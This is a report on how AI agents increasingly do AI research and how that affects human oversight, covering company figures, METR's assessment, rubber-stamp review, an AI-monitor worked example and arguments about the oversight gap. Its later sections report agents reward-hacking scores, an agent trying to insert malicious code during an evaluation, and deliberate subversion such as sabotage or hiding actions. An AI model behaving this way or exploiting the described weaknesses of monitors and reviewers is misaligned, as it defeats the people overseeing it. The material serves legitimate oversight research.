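# How automating AI research affects the gap between human oversight and control

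## How much of AI research is now done by AI

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development (R&D), from writing code to choosing experiments. Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that take many steps towards a goal using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how this work has changed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote code and documents themselves. From 2023, they also copied short snippets from chatbots. Agents that could write and edit whole files arrived in 2025, and agents now run code on their own and delegate hours of work to other agents.

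The share of AI research done by AI affects the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. A person who writes code usually understands it by the end, but when an agent writes it, someone has to review it separately to understand it. This extra work grows as agents take over more of the research.

### The stages of AI research

Companies improve their models mostly through many small changes. Someone proposes a different mix of training data, say, or a cheaper way to run the network. A team writes the code to try the idea on a small scale, runs the experiment and reads the results, and if the change helps, it goes into the next large training run. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides the whole process into six phases:

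- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue, and where to put people and computing power.
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build:** code and datasets.
- **Run:** training runs, tests of models, and the hardware underneath them.
- **Analyse:** the results of experiments and the behaviour of models.
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback and decisions.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) sorts the output of OpenAI's own coding agents by these phases. Output grew in every category between January and August. Code dominated in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have since grown considerably, but high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of the total.

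Deciding is therefore the phase people have kept. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic describes the same division and calls the human part research taste, meaning a sense of what is worth working on, which findings are sound and when to give up on an approach.

How much of the design of research AI can do depends on how much people have decided beforehand. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety and let them work on it on their own. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, shared findings with one another and tried again. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Agents can now design experiments towards a given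 goal, but Anthropic still reports large gaps in their ability to choose a worthwhile one.

Agents do more of the building than of any other part of AI research. An engineer typically states what the code should achieve, then directs and reviews the agent as it works out the method, writes the code and tests it. Some of this is work nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same.

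Running experiments also suits agents because success is easy to measure. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't show how much faster real training has become, but it is still fair to compare the models with each other and with the human. There is a more modest sign of the same change at OpenAI, where researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting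 experiments.

Analysis is harder to assess. Anthropic looked at real sessions in which a researcher and Claude worked on an open-ended investigation, such as why a model had scored poorly on a test, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 made the better choice 51% of the time, and its best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. So the models have become useful as a second opinion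 when an investigation is going wrong, but they are still far from able to run one.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises estimates OpenAI published in November 2026 of how often agents finish research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to its users. Anthropic's figures look higher, with a 76% success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026. However, the two companies sort tasks differently, and Anthropic relies on a Claude judge to decide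 what counts as success, so the difference does not show whose agents are better.

### Degrees of automation

Epoch AI has also proposed a scale for how much of a task AI does, similar to the one for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance and collaboration to AL4 and AL5. At AL4, AI leads the work, completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. At AL5, it works fully autonomously, and nobody needs to step in.

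As AI moves from assisting with a task to doing it autonomously, a person sees less of what happens between the instruction and the result. When a training run keeps crashing, for example, an AI assistant explains the error message to an engineer, who then finds the fault. An AI collaborator takes turns with the engineer trying fixes, and the engineer sees most of the steps. In a case Anthropic describes, Claude came close to leading the work. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting after another, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would have needed two to three days. With full autonomy, no engineer would have directed Claude to the problem.

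The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human involvement, including in the choice of what to build. Anthropic expects that the pace of progress would then depend on how much computing power was available and how quickly the systems found more efficient methods, with people mostly checking the work. A company can automate much of its research while people still choose the direction, and Anthropic thinks the field is probably heading there next.

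No company has reached the limiting case, but OpenAI has announced milestones on the way to it. By its own measurements, OpenAI reached one in September 2026 with an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

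### What the companies have published

The best-known figures are about code. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That is probably an undercount, because Anthropic's attribution method misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes files that no person wrote by hand. Anthropic also reports that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Elsewhere in the same document, it uses 2024 alone as the baseline, which makes little difference because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024.

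Eight times the code is not eight times the research. Anthropic itself calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and agents may simply write more of them. There is also a more basic reason, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as that part matters. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

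overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As an illustration, if coding took half of a project's time and became eight times faster, the whole project would go about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double its speed. The slower parts of the project would then take up most of the time, and at Anthropic, human code review is already one of them.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate from the eightfold figure how much more a researcher gets done (Kwa 2026). He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and applied several standard economic models. With every model, he estimated that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. This result depends heavily on the assumption about code quality, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

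Researchers' own estimates of how much AI increases their output vary widely. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research is more doubtful in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On a straightforward reading, it says, the claim means that Anthropic would be equally well off if it lost all its AI tools but every technical employee did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers that very unlikely. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times faster with AI tools, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Some of that difference may be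 because people got much faster at tasks that were not worth much.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. By August Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

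*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It arranged these into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge assigned the level of automation.

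Claude therefore produced most of the ratings of Claude. Using a separate judge guards against some errors, but similar models may well share a tendency to overrate what an agent did or to miss what a person did out of sight. The sampled data may also overstate the agents' role, because a task that leaves messages and files is easy to sample, whereas a conversation in which two people drop a bad idea may leave no record. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months also depends partly on the threshold for "leads". If many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved them all above it together. These problems don't cast doubt on the direction of the change, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact number.

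OpenAI instead measures how long its agents work. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure counts running time. An agent that runs for sixteen hours overnight adds two workdays, even if it produces nothing useful.

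Spending is a rough check on whether researchers find agents' time worth paying for. In August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November some were spending up to $23,000 a day.

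### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All the figures so far measure effort or activity, and most come from the companies they describe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the one attempt by an outside group to measure whether the models are improving faster as a result. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the assessment's design. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

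METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It stressed that this estimate is uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times that rate.

The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale for comparing models released at different times. METR found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast on this scale after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

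METR's access mattered for this result because the line includes models that Anthropic had not released. Those models make it hard to maintain that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that one could still hold that view based on the public models alone.

The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent climb look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. The first explanation would count against the headline figure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far a doubling on the index means a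 doubling on messier work.

Research can also speed up because a company buys more chips or hires more people. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

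Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. METR's confidence is therefore based on more than the test scores, which are the main public evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take on trust the finding that none is in sight.

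In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts what METR found in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches a threshold to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the early warning for that threshold.

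## The oversight gap: oversight needed, possible and achieved

The speed of AI research and the quality of human oversight can change independently. A company could double its pace and check the work more carefully, or keep its old pace and stop checking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which an actor understands the research process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs the actor wants.

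Understanding means knowing what the agents are doing, why they are doing it and what could go wrong. A person exercises control by taking actions such as sending back faulty code, correcting an analysis or halting a training run. Control is informed when understanding guides those actions. Someone who halts training runs at random has control over them but no oversight, because the decision isn't based on anything they know.

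The actor may be a researcher, a company or a society, and one actor's oversight can grow while another's shrinks. If automation lets a company operate with only a handful of researchers, those few might understand and control everything. Society would still have less oversight, because fewer people inside the company could object to a dangerous decision.

### Demand, capacity and the gap

Chan and colleagues separate three quantities:

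- **Oversight demand:** how much oversight the research needs.
- **Oversight capacity:** how much oversight people could perform with the expertise, time and tools available.
- **Oversight achieved:** how much oversight they in fact perform.

In these terms,

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved.

The formula leaves out capacity because the ability to check work has no effect until someone uses it. Suppose automation saves every engineer at a lab a day of coding a week, which raises the lab's capacity for oversight by the same amount. Oversight achieved also rises if the engineers spend that time reading what the agents wrote. If they launch more agents instead, oversight achieved stays the same and demand for oversight rises. Chan and colleagues also mention cost and negligence as reasons a company might leave capacity unused.

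It follows from these definitions that the gap has two parts:

oversight gap = (demand − capacity) + (capacity − achieved).

The first bracket is oversight that nobody could have performed, and better tools or more experts would reduce it. The second bracket is oversight that the company could have performed but did not. Better tools make this second part larger unless the company uses them.

How much oversight AI research needs is partly a matter of values. Oversight can make research safer and give people grounds for confidence in it, but it also costs money and slows the work. A regulator and a company racing its competitors would weigh these effects differently, so they would disagree about how much oversight is needed. Chan and colleagues avoid this dispute by tracking only changes in the demand for oversight. If agents start making more mistakes, the regulator and the company can still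 agree that the work needs more checking than it did last year.

With this solution, a company watching only for changes never learns when it has gone too far. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, make a similar complaint about the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, asking what values would indicate excessive risk. The disagreement about values can also return when trends have opposite effects on the demand for oversight. If agents make fewer mistakes per change but produce many more changes, deciding whether demand has risen requires a judgement about the stakes.

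Subtracting oversight achieved from oversight needed also requires a common unit, and Chan and colleagues do not propose one. If the need rises while oversight achieved falls, the gap widens in any unit. If both rise, whether the gap widens can depend on the unit. Hours of review are easy to count, but Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary.

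Even when oversight is measured in the right unit, a total can hide gaps in particular tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a similar "measurability gap", Δm = m_A − m_H, where m_A is the share of tasks that agents can do for less than a human wage and m_H is the share whose results people can afford to verify. If each share is one half but the two cover entirely different tasks, Δm is zero even though nobody can afford to verify anything the agents do. The paper therefore locates the danger in tasks that are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify, whatever the value of Δm. A lab likewise has a serious gap if it reviews its plotting scripts twice but never reviews its training data, even if its total hours of review look sufficient.

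### Four test cases

A team that approves every change its agents propose without understanding any of them achieves almost no oversight, because its control is not informed. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, call this ritual review and explain how a conscientious team could drift into it. Let G be the rate at which agents produce decisions that need approval, and H the rate at which a person can properly verify them. While G is no greater than H, approval reflects understanding. Once G is far above H, reviewers have too little time to work out what each decision does, so they rely on quicker signals, such as whether the automated tests passed. Each change is still recorded as approved by a named person, so the record doesn't show whether that person understood it.

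Romanchuk and Bondar add that more automated tests make the problem worse, because reading a test result always takes less effort than reading the code. They argue from assumptions, not measurements, and one assumption is that a person must sign off on each decision separately. More tests also catch more defects, so the code may become safer even if the reviewer understands less of it.

Some evidence suggests that people approve what they have not understood. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This is weak evidence by itself, since most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers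 refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. Real users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything.

The definition does not specify how much a reviewer must understand. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found the same problem in public policy, where the rules exclude rubber-stamping but set no standard for meaningful oversight. Bodkin and colleagues propose a standard for AI labs, under which the people responsible for a piece of research would explain it to independent auditors without AI assistance. They would need a thorough grasp of its design, the behaviour of the code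 and the process that led to it, and good familiarity with the findings. They would not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field knows. The team could divide the rest among its members as long as someone could answer for each important part. No lab has yet tried this. Anthropic's finding that Claude "leads" 26% of its research implies that people supervise and approve that work, but not that they understand it.

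The opposite failure occurs when a team understands the work but cannot stop it. Suppose a safety researcher notices that an agent has leaked test questions into the training data, but has no authority to stop the training run, so it continues. The researcher's understanding is part of the lab's capacity for oversight, but the lab achieves no oversight with it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists causal power as one of four conditions for effective oversight. Someone who can only watch, or whose stop button is broken, does not meet this condition. Gaube and colleagues warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates an illusion of control.

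Chan and colleagues name human labour and monitoring tools as examples of capacity, but awkwardly omit authority. Timing matters too, since a manager with full authority who hears about the leaked questions after training has finished could not have prevented the damage either. Sterz and colleagues' other conditions are knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. A reviewer too bored to concentrate lacks self-control in their sense, and one who wants the release to go out whatever the review finds lacks fitting intentions. Chan and colleagues' definition covers intentions only through the phrase about desired outputs, and leaves open whose desires count.

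An absence of oversight does not always mean there is an oversight gap, because the gap also depends on how much oversight is needed. Suppose that an AI researcher never makes a mistake, and nobody checks its work. Oversight achieved is zero, but Chan and colleagues treat greater reliability as lowering the demand for oversight. If the work truly needed no checking, the gap would also be zero.

Even if an AI researcher were flawless, nobody would know that without evidence. A company about to train its next model on the AI's advice needs evidence that the advice is sound, and gathering it is a form of oversight. The need for oversight can fall once the evidence is in, but a new model would need new evidence. "Flawless" is also ambiguous, since an AI could run every experiment perfectly in pursuit of a goal that people would have rejected. Bodkin and colleagues hold that people should have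 to oversee AI research until someone makes a strong safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe), which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop checking.

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run, and very few programmers ever look at those instructions. Compiler bugs are rare, and as O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* points out, when a program misbehaves, the programmer has probably misunderstood the language. The translation therefore needs little oversight. Programmers also keep control of what the program does, because they specify it exactly in the source code. Chan and colleagues use this as an analogy for how automation could help oversight, since higher-level languages let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend.

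Even compilers do not try to prove a program correct, according to Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), and programmers can rely on them only for properties that the language can express. Cryptographic code, for example, has to take the same time for every input, because attackers can use differences in timing to work out passwords. Most languages give programmers no way to specify this, and until recently there was no good way to make a compiler preserve it.

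Agents are harder to trust than compilers because a compiler must guarantee that its translation preserves the original's meaning, whereas language models can introduce subtle bugs. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) explains this difference in a survey of work that combines language models with compilers. Instructions in English are also much less exact than source code, so even an agent that tries to follow them has to guess. One common remedy in the survey is to have a conventional program check the model's output. That could work well when an agent makes training code faster and the results must stay the same, but it would help much less in deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

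### A worked example

Suppose a fictional lab, with invented numbers, makes 1,000 changes to its code and training methods each week, and a person spends half an hour reviewing each one. Five of the changes (0.5%) are dangerous, meaning that they contain a defect that could cause serious harm. Reviewers miss 20% of these, so on average one dangerous change gets through review each week.

Automation then raises the lab's output to 8,000 changes a week. Reviewing all of them would take 4,000 hours, and the staff have 500. So the lab installs a monitor, an AI system that reads the agents' changes and escalates suspicious ones to a person for a decision. The monitor escalates 800 changes a week and misses 20% of all dangerous changes. People review the 800 as carefully as before.

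| Per week | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Dangerous changes | 5 | 40 |
| Changes that people review | 1,000 | 800 |
| Hours of review | 500 | 400 |
| Dangerous changes the monitor misses | no monitor | 8 |
| Dangerous changes people miss | 1 | 6.4 |
| Dangerous changes that escape | 1 | 14.4 |

The lab has closed its oversight gap in hours. Without the monitor it would have been 3,500 hours short, but its staff now finish everything that reaches them with 100 hours to spare. The gap has still widened when measured by harm, because 14.4 dangerous changes now escape each week, up from one.

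Most of the increase comes from having eight times as many changes, and so eight times as many dangerous ones. Even if people had reviewed everything as before, 8 dangerous changes would have escaped. The rest comes from the new arrangement, in which the lab catches a dangerous change only if the monitor and the reviewer both notice it. That happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so 36% of dangerous changes escape instead of 20%.

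Even a monitor that missed nothing would not undo this, because people would still miss 8 of the 40 dangerous changes. The lab could let the monitor block everything it flags without asking a person. Then only the 8 dangerous changes that the monitor misses would get through, but it would also block 768 harmless changes a week.

If the miss rates stay the same, the lab can return to one escape a week only by making dangerous changes rarer. Writing r for the rate of dangerous changes,

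8,000 × r × 0.36 = 1, so r ≈ 0.035%.

That is about one change in 2,900, so each change would have to be roughly fourteen times less likely to be dangerous than before. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.035%, the lab would have to examine about 8,600 randomly chosen changes, more than a week's output, and find no dangerous ones. This assumes that the inspectors never miss a dangerous change.

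People may miss more than the assumed 20%. Anthropic's testers missed 86%, although they were responding to a single command rather than spending half an hour on a change. If the lab's reviewers also missed 86%, 4.3 dangerous changes would go uncaught each week before automation and 35.6 after it.

### The arguments for widening and narrowing

Chan and colleagues list ways in which automation could move the gap in either direction, without concluding which will prevail. The argument that it will widen the gap can combine them like this:

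1. Automation increases the number of changes, experiments and decisions that need checking, and faster progress raises the stakes of each.
2. The rate of dangerous defects will not fall by enough to offset this.
3. Oversight demand will therefore rise.
4. The oversight that people perform will not keep up, because they have limited time, lose touch with work they no longer do themselves, and find the results harder to understand.
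5. Monitors and other tools will not make up the difference.
6. Oversight achieved will therefore fall, or rise by less than demand, and the gap will widen.

The argument that automation will narrow the gap starts from the same changes in how people work:

1. Automation frees researchers' time, and agents leave much fuller records of their work than people do.
2. AI tools can check that work continuously, and do so better or more cheaply than people.
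3. Oversight capacity will therefore rise.
4. Companies will use enough of the new capacity to raise oversight achieved.
5. Agents will make fewer dangerous mistakes as they improve, so that oversight demand falls or rises by less than oversight achieved.
6. The gap will therefore narrow.

The arguments conflict most directly over defects. In June 2026, according to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic rated Claude's code as roughly equal in quality to its engineers' code and expected it to be strictly better within the year. Equal quality would not prevent the demand for oversight from rising. If an agent's changes are as likely to be dangerous as a person's and there are eight times as many, there are eight times as many dangerous changes to find. Somewhat better code would not be enough either, because in the worked example the rate of dangerous changes would have to fall to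 an eighth, even if people still reviewed every change.

The claim that human oversight won't keep up has some support from open-source AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026 human reviewers on these projects wrote less than half as many comments per line of code as in early 2024. Fewer comments may mean less attention, though they could also mean cleaner code. But the argument that the oversight gap will widen also assumes that labs use work nobody has checked. A lab could refuse to use any change that nobody had understood, which would slow its research while changes waited for review. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, which suggests that it still holds some work back.

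The argument that automation could narrow the gap depends heavily on oversight tools. It is practical to record everything an AI agent does and have a monitor read it all, while few people would accept such surveillance of themselves. It is unclear whether the monitors would catch enough problems. In a blog post also called *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues wrote that automating oversight could ease some of their concerns, but that they did not know whether it would be enough. The argument also assumes that companies will use their new capacity for oversight, which better tools cannot guarantee.

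CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that experts who disagree about how far automation will speed up AI progress also hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so new evidence may not resolve their dispute. Disagreements about the oversight gap may also be hard to resolve with evidence when they concern the stakes of a decision or the future conduct of companies. Disagreements about defect rates and the share of dangerous changes that a monitor misses should be easier to resolve, because a lab can measure both.

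## What raises or lowers the need for oversight

One way to measure the need for oversight is by the harm the research would do if nobody checked it. This is roughly a product of three factors:

oversight demand ≈ N × p × h

N is the number of outputs, such as code changes, experiments and decisions. The failure rate p is the share of outputs that are wrong or that the agent's operators had not authorised, and h is the average harm from one such failure if nobody notices it.

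Automation raises N and, if it speeds up AI progress, may raise h too. Chan and colleagues say p might also rise because AI systems may lack some ability, have been trained on data that an attacker poisoned, or have learned to score well without doing the task properly.

Because the factors multiply, an improvement in one can offset a worsening in another. If a lab's agents produce eight times as much, fail half as often and do 1.5 times as much harm with each failure, demand for oversight rises sixfold.

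### How much work there is to check

Anthropic's eightfold increase in code may not need eight times as much checking, because much of the extra work may be routine and easy to undo. A wrong label on a chart takes a few minutes to fix, but an error in the data for a large training run can waste weeks of computing or affect a released model.

Accounting for this requires calculating the expected harm separately for each kind of work and adding the results. The fictional lab from the previous section went from 1,000 changes a week to 8,000. Suppose that 100 of the original changes were consequential, and that automation doubled these to 200 while the rest of the growth was routine. Suppose also that 0.5% of changes of either kind are faulty, and that a faulty routine change does one unit of harm while a faulty consequential change does 100.

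| Per week | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine changes | 900 | 7,800 |
| Consequential changes | 100 | 200 |
| Expected harm from routine changes | 4.5 | 39 |
| Expected harm from consequential changes | 50 | 100 |
| Total expected harm | 54.5 | 139 |

The lab makes eight times as many changes, but the expected harm is only about 2.6 times as large. Consequential changes are 2.5% of the total after automation and account for 72% of the harm, so the lab could meet most of the need for oversight by checking those changes carefully. OpenAI's figures partly support this argument, since high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what its agents produce. But code can also be consequential, and code output has grown most visibly.

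The argument also assumes that someone can tell routine work from consequential work in advance, which is itself a form of oversight. This judgment is easy to get wrong because an agent may do something consequential while carrying out a routine task. For example, the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a routine evaluation in July 2026 during which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

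Changes that are easy to undo can still do lasting harm if they go unnoticed for long enough. An engineer can fix a bug in an evaluation script in a minute, but if the bug has been there for three months, the lab may have chosen its training methods based on wrong scores.

### Errors in AI-written code

The failure rate p combines several kinds of failure that call for different oversight. In an honest error, an agent tries to do the task and gets it wrong. In reward hacking, it scores well on the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In deliberate subversion, it works against the people overseeing it, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding what it did.

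Tests and spot checks work well on honest errors, which occur whether or not anyone is looking for them. Reward hacking concentrates wherever the check is weakest, so running the same check more often helps little. The lab needs another measure that the agent cannot see or influence. To guard against subversion, the lab also needs records that the agent cannot alter and firm limits on what the agent can do.

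The evidence on honest errors is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cotroneo and colleagues, which found that code from several language models contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities than human-written code, but fewer problems that make code hard to maintain. AI companies now use much stronger models. In June 2026, Anthropic rated Claude's code as roughly equal in quality to its engineers' code. Later that summer, however, Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers still had to check AI-written code line by line, because the AI too often invented something that did not work.

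Both reports could be true if engineers remove most of the faults before the code goes into use. In that case the equal quality would partly result from oversight, and Claude's code could still need more checking than a person's. To separate these effects, Chan and colleagues suggest recording how much oversight each output received and whether it was defective. A lab could then compare outputs that received the same amount of checking.

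As models improve, they may eventually make fewer errors than people. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October 2026. But people tend to give better agents harder work. A team that moved its agents from two-to-four-hour tasks in March to four-to-eight-hour tasks in October would have seen the failure rate fall only from 77% to 65%.

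Many of these failures are probably harmless, since a program that crashes is easy to notice. Failures that look like successes create most of the need for oversight, and a success rate is little help in estimating how common they are.

An agent that makes fewer mistakes than a person may still need a person to check it. Chan and colleagues propose comparing AI systems that work alone with teams in which people review and redirect the AI's work. If the teams do better, human oversight still improves the results, even if the AI outperforms a person working alone.

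### Reward hacking in automated research

Much of AI research involves trying to raise a number, such as a test score or the speed of a training run, which gives agents plenty of opportunity for reward hacking. This was a problem in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, where agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. The agents could not see the correct answers, so they sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. Anthropic allowed unlimited submissions and found that this made the reward hacking worse. A cap suppressed the hacking only when it allowed about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared.

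The agents also found many ways to solve the maths and coding tasks without the kind of training the experiment was about, so Anthropic used those tasks only to check whether ideas carried over from one dataset to another. In this case people noticed the problem and changed the experiment, but that took the sort of close attention that automation is supposed to save.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines the problem on a larger scale, with thousands of attempts by three frontier models in five agent set-ups. The agents try to improve algorithms and GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. They see only a quick measure of success, while the researchers hold back more realistic tasks to check whether the improvements are real. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that research of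 this kind has found visible and hidden results diverge more on longer and more complex tasks. If so, p could rise as labs give their agents longer tasks.

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that makes AI research agents, tested what happens when AI improves such an agent. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on a set of research tasks with a fixed budget, repeatedly editing code to raise its score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code, runs the new version on the same tasks, and keeps it if it beats the best version so far.

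The inner agent sees a public score as it works, but the outer loop grades it on private data, so a trick that raises only the public score doesn't help a new version get selected.

Srikanth and colleagues call AIDE²'s work recursive self-improvement, but it is much narrower than an AI system building its successor. AIDE² rewrote the code around a language model that controls its search and memory, but left the model unchanged. People also chose the tasks and how to grade them. In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the agent's average private score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, a field that none of the selection tasks covered.

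The researchers measured reward hacking on a type of task that was not used in the selection. Each agent had to make GPU kernels run faster when tested in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into the training code of three neural networks to see how much of the speedup remained. Across 38 combinations of kernel and network, the original agent reward-hacked in 55%, a version from about halfway through the run in 39%, and the final version in 32%. The human-built agent did so in 39%.

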